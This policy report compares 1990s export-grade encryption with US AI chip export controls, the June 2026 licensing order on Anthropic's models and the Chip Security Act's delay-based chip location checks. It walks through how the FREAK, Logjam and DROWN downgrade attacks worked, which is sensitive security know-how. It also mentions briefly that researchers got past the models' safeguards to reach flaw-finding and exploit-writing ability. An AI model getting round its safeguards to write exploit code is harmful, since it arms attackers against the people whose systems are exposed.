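# Export-grade cryptography as a precedent for AI export controls and chip mandates

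## What export-grade cryptography was and why its harm lasted

Export-grade cryptography is encryption limited to short keys so that US rules of the 1990s would allow its export. American companies shipped it abroad inside browsers and server software and sold stronger versions at home. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, which showed that millions of web servers still had the weak code. An attacker could exploit it against people whose own software had long since stopped using it.

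Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and some proposals would build location checks or remote controls into the chips. Critics of these measures cite export-grade encryption, saying that Washington tried something similar then and left everybody less safe. Judging the comparison requires knowing how the encryption failed and how much of the failure the encryption rule caused.

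### The rule and what it produced

Until 1996 US law treated strong encryption as a munition, on the same control list as tanks and missiles, and the State Department licensed its export. To sell abroad without a licensing fight, software companies had to ship weaker encryption, which in practice meant symmetric keys of about 40 bits and RSA and Diffie-Hellman keys of at most 512 bits. A symmetric key is the shared secret that encrypts the traffic itself, and RSA and Diffie-Hellman are the two methods that let computers establish that secret when they have never communicated before. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2015) describes the 512-bit limit as an attempt to keep traffic readable by the National Security Agency (NSA) while leaving it supposedly secure enough for commerce.

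In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, whose export office is now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The real loosening came in 2000, when companies gained permission to put 128-bit ciphers in products for customers all over the world, as Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* notes. (The decade's other fights over encryption, about the PGP email program, Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over publishing source code and the government's Clipper chip, did not turn on short keys.)

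Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time, designed SSL under these rules. SSL, whose later versions are called TLS, was the protocol that secured web pages. American servers had to work with both the strong browser sold in the United States and the weak one sold abroad, so SSL supported both strong and weak cryptography. Server software included both too, even on machines whose owners never exported anything.

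### What a short key costs to break

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, while a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) tested 515 million 40-bit keys a second on a single graphics card. At that speed, the card would take about 36 minutes to try every 40-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 2 × 10²² years, more than a trillion times the age of the universe, so buying more cards would not make the search practical.

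RSA keys have to be much longer than symmetric keys because an attacker can break them without trying every candidate. An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. The running time of the best known method, the number field sieve, grows roughly as exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)). That comes to about 2⁶⁴ steps for a 512-bit number and about 2¹¹⁷ for the 2048-bit numbers common today. These estimates are crude because the formula leaves out factors that matter in practice, but they show why a 512-bit limit gave weak protection.

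In the early 1990s cryptographers thought an organisation could break a 512-bit key for a few million dollars. The first public factorisation of a number that size came in 1999 and took about seven months. By October 2015 it took four hours on Amazon computers rented for $75, and Goodin (2015) reported that even novices could follow the instructions. The blog post *How to crack RSA-512 on off-the-shelf hardware in 4 days* (2022) describes breaking a key on one six-core desktop.

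### How a browser and a server agree on a method

A weak encryption method is harmless if nobody uses it, and TLS has a procedure meant to keep weak methods from being used. The browser first sends a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a named set of encryption methods for one connection. The server picks a suite from the list and tells the browser its choice. It also sends a certificate, a signed document that ties its public key to the site's name. The two sides then agree on a secret.

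Finally, each side sends a "Finished" message containing a checksum of the whole conversation so far, computed with the new secret. If someone on the network altered the browser's list, the checksums won't match and the connection fails.

That check is the defence against a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two parties use a weaker method than the best one both support. But an attacker who can work out the secret before the handshake ends can also forge the checksums. Strong keys make this infeasible, whereas export keys were weak enough that an attacker could do it with enough engineering work.

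### Three attacks

By 2015 the mainstream browsers no longer offered export suites. In *A Messy State of the Union*, a reissue of their 2015 paper, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) describe how browsers ended up with export keys anyway. The team had built a tool that sends messages to TLS software in the wrong order and records which programs accept them. Several programs accepted a message that belongs only in an export handshake, a flaw that the FREAK attack (Factoring RSA Export Keys) exploits.

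1. The browser asks for an ordinary RSA connection. An attacker on the network between browser and server intercepts the request and asks the server for an export suite instead.
2. The server sends its certificate, which contains a strong key, and then an extra message with a temporary 512-bit RSA key that it has signed.
3. The attacker passes both on, but changes the server's reply so that it names ordinary RSA. A correct browser would reject the extra message, since ordinary RSA handshakes never include one. The faulty browsers accepted it and replaced the strong key with the weak one.
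4. The browser encrypts its secret with the weak key. The attacker, who has factored that key, reads the secret, forges the Finished message and can now read and change everything.

Making new RSA keys is slow, so many servers made one temporary key and reused it until somebody restarted them, typically for days. This gave an attacker time to fetch the key, factor it and come back while the server was still using it. With a new key for each connection, the attack should have failed, because factoring takes hours and a handshake takes seconds. According to the team's bug report, copied on Vulners, each factoring job took 7 to 11 hours and cost about $70 to $100.

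An internet-wide scan found that more than 25% of HTTPS (secure web) servers still supported export RSA. Press coverage at the time gave a higher figure, quoted in Schneier on Security's *FREAK* (2015), of over 36% of some 14 million sites. The lower figure, from the paper, is safer to cite. The faulty clients included most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop ones, among them Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer. Green pointed out in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) that the exposed sites included www.nsa.gov, whitehouse.gov and the FBI's page for tips.

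Logjam, an attack from later in 2015, needs no bug in the browser. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, a reissue of their original paper) traces it to the TLS protocol itself. The attack targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, where both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each can then compute the shared secret, gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper has to recover a or b from the remainders, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Export suites capped p at 512 bits.

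The server signs p, g and its own remainder to prevent tampering, but the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite. The attacker can therefore rewrite the browser's list to request export Diffie-Hellman. The server replies with a signed 512-bit prime, and the attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The browser accepts it because the format is right and the signature is valid.

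The attacker now has to find b while the browser waits. Most of the work depends only on the prime p, so an attacker can do it in advance and reuse it against every server that shares that prime. Without that preparation, finding b in time would be hopeless. Of the popular sites that still allowed export Diffie-Hellman, 92% used one of two primes, and the more common one was hard-coded in many versions of the Apache web server. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each prime, or roughly 89,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). After that, breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds. Browsers usually time out sooner, but the team could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it meaningless warning messages.

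The attack worked against 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, and against 3.4% of all HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust. The paper also estimates that an attacker who had broken every 512-bit prime could have read traffic to only 118 of the popular sites by listening alone, because browsers and servers normally agree on stronger encryption. By forcing the downgrade, the same attacker could have read traffic to 45,100 of them.

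Whereas FREAK and Logjam put an export-grade key into the victim's own connection, DROWN works even when the victim's browser and the server use modern TLS with a strong 2048-bit key and no export cipher. The attacker only needs a server that holds the same private key and still accepts SSLv2, the first public version of the protocol that became TLS. That server can be a different machine, such as the company's mail server. SSLv3 had replaced SSLv2 in 1996, and according to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*, security professionals saw no threat in servers' leftover SSLv2 support because modern browsers would not use it.

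The attacker first records about 1,000 of the victim's connections. In each, the browser has encrypted a secret with the server's RSA key. Anyone can alter an RSA message predictably without being able to read it, because multiplying the encrypted text by sᵉ, where e is a public number, multiplies the hidden message by s. The attacker alters a recorded message this way, sends it to the SSLv2 server as though opening a new connection, and asks for a 40-bit export cipher. The server decrypts the message, uses five bytes of the result as the secret part of the key, and immediately replies with data encrypted with that key. Five bytes is only 40 bits, so the attacker can find them by trying every possibility.

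Then the attacker sends the same altered message again. If the decrypted message is in the correct format, the server uses the same five bytes as before. Otherwise it generates random ones, a precaution programmers had added against an attack from 1998, and its reply doesn't fit the earlier five. The attacker learns from each pair of connections whether the altered message was well formed and, if it was, five bytes of its contents. With about 40,000 connections and 2⁵⁰ trial decryptions, the attacker can recover the secret of one recorded session in a thousand, and that session may contain a password.

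Aviram and colleagues ran the full attack in under eight hours on rented Amazon machines for $440. They found that 33% of all HTTPS servers, or about 11.5 million, were vulnerable. Only 17% of all HTTPS servers supported SSLv2 themselves, and the other vulnerable servers shared a key with a machine that did.

### How much of this was the rule's fault

FREAK, Logjam and the general form of DROWN all depend on weak methods that the export rule put into the protocol. The rule also made the protocol more complicated. Because it allowed only 40 secret bits, SSLv2 sends part of each export key unencrypted. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, mistakenly accepted unencrypted key bytes for strong ciphers too, which let an attacker guess the real key one byte at a time. With this bug, DROWN took less than a minute on one processor, and 26% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable to this form of the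 attack. The bug dated from 1998 or earlier, and a programmer removed it by accident in March 2015 while fixing something else.

The weak methods remained available for fifteen years after 2000 mostly out of habit. The TLS 1.1 standard deprecated the export suites in 2006, but software libraries kept including them and many operators never disabled them. Operators get no complaints for leaving an old suite enabled, and removing it may cut off a customer with an old machine. Some operators tried to disable them, but a bug in OpenSSL let an outsider select SSLv2 export ciphers even on servers configured to refuse them.

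Plain mistakes caused the rest of the harm. FREAK depended on browsers accepting a message they should have refused, and Logjam depended on protocol designers leaving one field out of a signature. The export rules required neither mistake. A defender of the rules could add that old cryptography stays in use even without government interference. Aviram and colleagues list obsolete technology unconnected to export policy, such as the RSA message format that DROWN exploits.

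Other obsolete cryptography also stays in use, but that does not excuse the export rule. Most of it was respectable when people installed it and had some useful years, whereas the export suites were deliberately weak from the day they shipped, on the theory that only the NSA had the resources to exploit them. Adrian and colleagues observe that after two decades of better algorithms and faster computers, others could exploit them too. The rule was necessary, but not sufficient, to cause the harm.

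The three papers measure exposure to these attacks, and none documents a criminal or a government using one on a real victim. The DROWN team said at disclosure that it had no reason to believe anyone had. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no attacks happened, because a browser under a FREAK or Logjam attack shows an ordinary secure connection. Still, the evidence doesn't support presenting the episode as a record of stolen data. Adrian and colleagues argue that the NSA may have been breaking Diffie-Hellman on a large scale, but their argument concerns 1024-bit primes of ordinary commercial strength, though people sometimes cite it as if it were about export keys. Exposure shrank once researchers had demonstrated practical attacks. Browser makers began refusing short keys, and by 2019 SSL Labs put the share of HTTPS servers open to DROWN at 1.2%.

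### Five conditions

The three attacks share features that suggest why export-grade cryptography was harmful for so long. The list below is this report's analysis, not the papers'.

1. The rule weakens a protection that users rely on. Refusing to sell somebody a lock is a different act from selling a lock that opens too easily.
2. The weakened version spreads to people the rule was not aimed at. The limit was for foreign customers, and it ended up on the NSA's own website.
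3. An outsider can exploit the weakness without the user's consent. The attackers in these papers needed no insider and no stolen password, only a position on the network and some rented computers.
4. The weakness stays in place after the rule is lifted, because removing it is a separate job that falls to thousands of people with little reason to do it.
5. Attacking it gets cheaper with time, so a weakness that only a rich government could use at the start is open to hobbyists later.

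All five factors were necessary for the harm. If the weak suites had stayed inside browsers sold abroad, for instance, they would have disappeared when those browsers did. If factoring a 512-bit number still cost millions of dollars, hardly anyone except a few embassies would need to worry about the leftover code.

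## Limits on selling AI chips and models since 2022

Since 2022 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has sold China deliberately slowed versions of its products because US rules require a licence for the fast ones. These are literally export-grade products, like the 40-bit browsers of the 1990s. But a slow processor does not make a computer easier to break into, so most of the comparison fails. The two cases can still be compared on whether such limits work and what they cost American companies.

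### The thresholds and the chips built to fit them

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits in October 2022. It required exporters to get a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of speed that BIS later named total processing performance. BIS would normally refuse the licence. Data exchange matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and these chips constantly pass results to each other.

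Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the multiplication gives about the same score whichever figure the manufacturer quotes. Only speed on dense matrices counts, not the doubled figure that Nvidia advertises for matrices with many zeros. Here is the calculation at 16 bits for Nvidia's H100, a leading chip for training large models, and for the H20, a later chip for China:

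- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100 scores 3.3 times the threshold, and the H20 scores about half of it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20's 8-bit speed as 296 trillion operations per second, which gives the same score of 2,368.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could comply by slowing either feature. It slowed the links between chips and left their processing speed unchanged. The results were the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market.

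| Chip | Total processing performance | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 |

A year later BIS dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. Officials said they meant to stop sales of the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. The revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also introduced performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored under 4,800. Data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 now also need a licence if their density is 5.92 or more. Companies may sell a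 lower tier of chips to China if they notify BIS first and it doesn't object. This tier covers scores from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and scores of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

The H20 falls just below these thresholds. Its score of 2,368 is under the 2,400 threshold for one part of the lower tier. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, which is under the 3.2 threshold for the other part. Wccftech counted 78 active cores, 41% fewer than the 132 in the fastest H100. The H20's score is 85% lower, so each remaining core must also do these operations at about a quarter of the usual rate.

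The 2023 limits did not restrict memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. A language model's weights (its learned numbers) have to be read from memory for roughly every word it produces, so memory often determines its speed. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* estimated that the H20 was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites this advantage in arguing for tighter limits, because developers now run models extensively as part of training them.

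Washington loosened the rules in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. This makes the H200 eligible, which has the H100's processing speed and better memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. Sellers still need a licence, and must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, ship China no more than half of what they ship to American customers, and have an independent US laboratory test samples.

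The newest rule deals with rented chips. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use data centres in third countries to rent chips they couldn't buy. In its 2023 revision, BIS noted reports of Chinese companies using foreign data centres, but the rule against this took effect only on 19 November 2026.

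According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,824 units each. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on.

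### Slow chips and the five conditions

None of these limits weakens a security protection. A bank that trains a fraud detector on H20s waits longer for the result, but the delay doesn't help anyone read its records. The limits create no weakness that outsiders could exploit, let alone one that gets easier to attack as computers improve.

American data centres also have no need to adopt the slow chips. American servers had to support export encryption to communicate with browsers sold abroad, but a data centre in Virginia can exchange data with one in Shanghai without a slow mode. The H20s that Nvidia sold to China would stay slow if Washington repealed the rules, but their owners would have a strong reason to replace them, because slow chips take more time and electricity to do the same work. Operators who left export cipher suites switched on had no such incentive to remove them.

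Chip rules could still damage security by cutting off software updates. The 2022 rule mostly avoids this through an exception that lets companies repair and update chips they exported lawfully, but the exception does not cover the rule's separate restrictions on Chinese supercomputers. If a vendor needed a licence to fix a security flaw in one of those supercomputers and BIS refused it, the flaw would remain for outsiders to exploit. That would be much closer to 1990s export-grade cryptography than any limit on chip speed is. BIS could prevent it by exempting security fixes.

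### Lewis's argument from the 1990s speed limits

James Lewis argues in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that 1990s US limits on exports of fast computers are a better precedent for chip thresholds than encryption controls are. The government measured computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required export licences above a threshold. Buyers got around the threshold by combining slower chips. Ordinary chips also improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the threshold to match what foreign companies sold.

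BIS has tried to deal with the first problem through the link test in 2022 and performance density in 2023, but the second remains. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every year and a half, or increased roughly sevenfold in four years, while the 4,800 limit has not changed since 2022. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, already exceeds it, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. BIS exempted chips not meant for data centres so that the 2023 limits wouldn't cover more and more consumer products, but the exemption applies only to chips below the same 4,800 limit.

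An outdated chip threshold is a nuisance to sellers or useless to the government, but an outdated encryption key puts its users in danger. The threshold is also far easier to replace, because BIS can publish a new number, as it did in 2023 and 2026, without the operators of millions of servers having to do anything.

Lewis argues more broadly that controls drive buyers to foreign suppliers. When the United States restricted satellite exports, European companies developed their own components and advertised them as free of US controls. Foreign encryption vendors did the same and were displacing American ones until the restrictions ended. Lewis expects chip controls to eventually strengthen China's chip industry. He accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes costlier and its products worse, but thinks these effects are too small to justify the damage to American business.

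Lewis's argument differs from the one based on FREAK and Logjam. He objects that the encryption rules lost American companies sales, which he says they recovered once the rules were gone. The weak cipher suites, however, remained. Both arguments draw on the same history, but evidence for one does not support the other.

For chips, the evidence so far shows slower substitution than Lewis's examples suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million to China, mostly H800s and H20s. Chinese buyers were still taking the slowed American product in large numbers two years after the first limits. (They may also leave for reasons other than speed: in 2025 Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20.)

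Advanced chips differ from encryption mainly in how they are made. A few good programmers in any country could write strong encryption, but advanced chips need factories full of specialised machines, many of which the 2022 rule also restricted. CFR concludes that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Another Institute for Progress report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would shrink the American advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how many chips China would buy and how widely developers adopt a 4-bit number format that newer chips support and the H200 lacks.

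DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained leading models on American chips it had bought legally. *The H20 Problem* attributes this to restrictions that came too late, but the case also fits Lewis's view that lesser chips are often good enough. The 2024 figures are strong evidence that China could not replace Nvidia quickly, but they can't show what its chip industry will look like after ten years of guaranteed demand at home, which is about how long the changes took in Lewis's satellite and drone examples.

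### From model weights to model access

The government has had more trouble deciding what to control in AI models. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It created a worldwide licensing system for chips and the first export control on model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The control covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains, only closed weights, meaning those the developer keeps private.

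Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it in the same rule that restricted rented chips. Many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the repeal.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed a report that researchers had got past the models' safeguards and gained access to their full ability to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could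 not separate out foreign users at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step.

The legal basis was uncertain throughout. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November rule on rented chips is more conventional because it requires a licence for the chips that go into the data centre.

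The order did resemble export-grade encryption in that a rule for foreigners ended up affecting Americans, because the company couldn't separate the two groups. But the Americans temporarily lost a service instead of receiving a weakened one, and an outage leaves no faulty code on their computers.

Withholding these models can still weaken security. A model that finds unknown flaws helps the people who fix them, and foreign defenders lost access along with foreign attackers. The department seems to have recognised this, since the partners it approved on 26 June were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. But the flaws were already in the software, and the order at most delayed their discovery.

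A developer would have to make a true export-grade model worse at spotting security flaws before selling it abroad. Programmers would use the model to write code, some of which would go into products sold everywhere, and the extra flaws would remain after the rule ended. None of the measures of 2025 and 2026 required any such weakening.

### PGP and the problem of copies

TechCrunch and other commentators compared the June order with the government's fight over PGP, an email encryption program that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released for free in 1991. PGP offered strong encryption and had no weakened version for foreign users. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's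 source code as a book, which people could legally ship abroad, scan and turn back into software.

*Bernstein v. United States* began in 1995, after the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a three-judge appeals panel upheld the ruling 2–1 in 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case helped to change policy but left no binding appellate ruling that code is speech.

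Both disputes were about whether a government can keep something that can be copied inside its borders, and whether it is allowed to try. Neither involved a deliberate weakness in the product. PGP made its users safer, and the controls failed because nobody could recall the copies.

How well the PGP comparison fits AI depends on where the model's weights are. Anthropic's customers never received Fable 5's weights. They sent text to the company's servers and got text back, so Anthropic could cut off access worldwide in a day. Zimmermann could not withdraw PGP from people who already had copies. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether controls on hosted models can work, though it may still be a fair warning about the burden on legitimate users.

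Published weights are much more like PGP, because once people have downloaded them, an order to the developer changes little. The Diffusion Rule did not cover them. A closed model could end up in the same position overnight if a thief copied its weights. But PGP ran on any home computer, while the largest models need expensive chips, so limits on chips still affect who can run a copied model for millions of users. *Bernstein* is also most relevant to published weights, because a ban on publishing them would raise the question of whether they are speech. The answer isn't obvious, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, and nobody can read billions of learned numbers that way.

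## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Limits on who may buy a chip do little if the buyer can secretly ship it on to China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to do that. Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly fooled inspectors by putting out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

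On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips. He said the chips were diverted "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

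He also described how Nvidia had tried to check on one buyer, Singapore-based Megaspeed. Data centres often leave new computers in their boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia's staff came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want them to look in all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

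The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of checking on exported AI chips. The bill's first version came fairly close to requiring a tracking device in every chip, which is what critics who cite export-grade encryption tend to picture. Later versions are much looser.

### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga's original text, from May 2025, would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification in advanced AI chips before export. Commerce would also have had a year to study further functions, such as ways to check what a chip is computing or change how a smuggled chip works. It would then have had to require any it judged appropriate. This second stage could have led Commerce to require remote control of chips as well as location checks.

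The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute from July 2025, was milder. It extended the first deadline to a year and removed both of those functions from the list of things to study. It also let on-site audits and certifications by American companies count as location checks, alongside signals from the chip. Under a closing clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a set area) or location hardware. The clause is weaker than a ban because Commerce could still require these under other powers.

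The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a third text on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, exported chips must have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time. The study of further functions now has a two-year deadline, and Commerce "may" require the results, whereas the first version used "shall". Any such requirement might not take effect until four years after the Act passes.

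The new wording requires less information than the old. A company must be able to show that a chip has not gone to China or another destination of concern, but it doesn't need to know which building the chip is in. Inspections alone can satisfy the text, so the Commerce Department would decide whether to impose a chip mandate, meaning a legal duty to build a function into the chip.

Rehman objects that the text calls only for "periodic" inspections, so owners might get enough warning to move things before inspectors arrive. The Super Micro allegations support this objection and suggest that even a surprise visit could fail if inspectors only read stickers.

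The best-supported figure for the committee vote is 42–0. The committee record reproduced in CongressDocket's *Various Measures* (2026) lists that recorded vote, and *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead described a voice vote, in which individual votes are not counted.

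In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. Politico called his endorsement significant (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Negotiators could release the defence bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 5 December the Chip Security Act is close to passing but is not law, and its final wording may differ from the committee's.

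### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

The signal-based option in these texts is delay-based verification, also called ping-based verification. It uses attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a signature made using a secret key stored on the chip. Nvidia's advanced chips already have such keys.

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
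2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the distance d, in kilometres, has an upper limit:

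d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2

A reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km of the server. It is probably a good deal closer, since cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the signing take time. (Light in a vacuum covers 300 km per millisecond, so a server that allowed for links faster than ordinary fibre would have to use 750 km.)

This is enough to tell many pairs of places apart. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 ms to answer a server in Singapore over fibre, and a 5 ms reply rules Shanghai out. Places near a border are harder to distinguish. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply in under 3.3 ms to exclude it. Using more servers helps, because each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be inside all the circles.

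A late reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or somebody may have slowed the reply on purpose. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all. The check can only clear a chip, so lawmakers have to decide what happens when it doesn't. The committee's text would have Commerce write a rule requiring companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

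This kind of check might have worked against the scheme prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. The replicas had stickers with the right serial numbers, but they couldn't have signed a random number. The real servers in China could have answered too slowly or not at all, and either would have been a reason to send an inspector to ask to see the machines running.

### Cost, readiness and limits

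Avellar and Grunewald, the latter of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for checks that could be ready in about a year, and they include delay-based verification. A rudimentary prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which would time replies to servers that Nvidia runs. Using earlier estimates by Brass and Aarne, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

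Even the highest of those yearly figures is about half a percent of the $2.4 billion that Faisal says Nvidia made in China last quarter from its less advanced chips. But the figures cover software and servers, not the work of investigating alerts. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government itself would spend $12 million under the committee text from 2026 to 2031.

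Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks against several alternatives:

| Method | Effectiveness | Burden on the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export paperwork | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, hidden ownership |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive, and staff can stage equipment |
| Live video | Medium | Relatively invasive | Faked video |
| Returning randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers |
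| Delay-based check | High | Not invasive | Works only on connected chips |

For the random returns, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a place such as a US embassy. This may be less disruptive than it sounds, because data centres already replace some of their chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year.

The "high" rating for delay-based checks seems generous. The method cannot locate chips during shipping and storage, and Huang's testimony suggests that storage can last for months. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that a determined smuggler could manipulate the delays or compromise a landmark server. They propose a registry of where each chip should be and a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. They consider a check worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive,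 even if some smugglers get past it.

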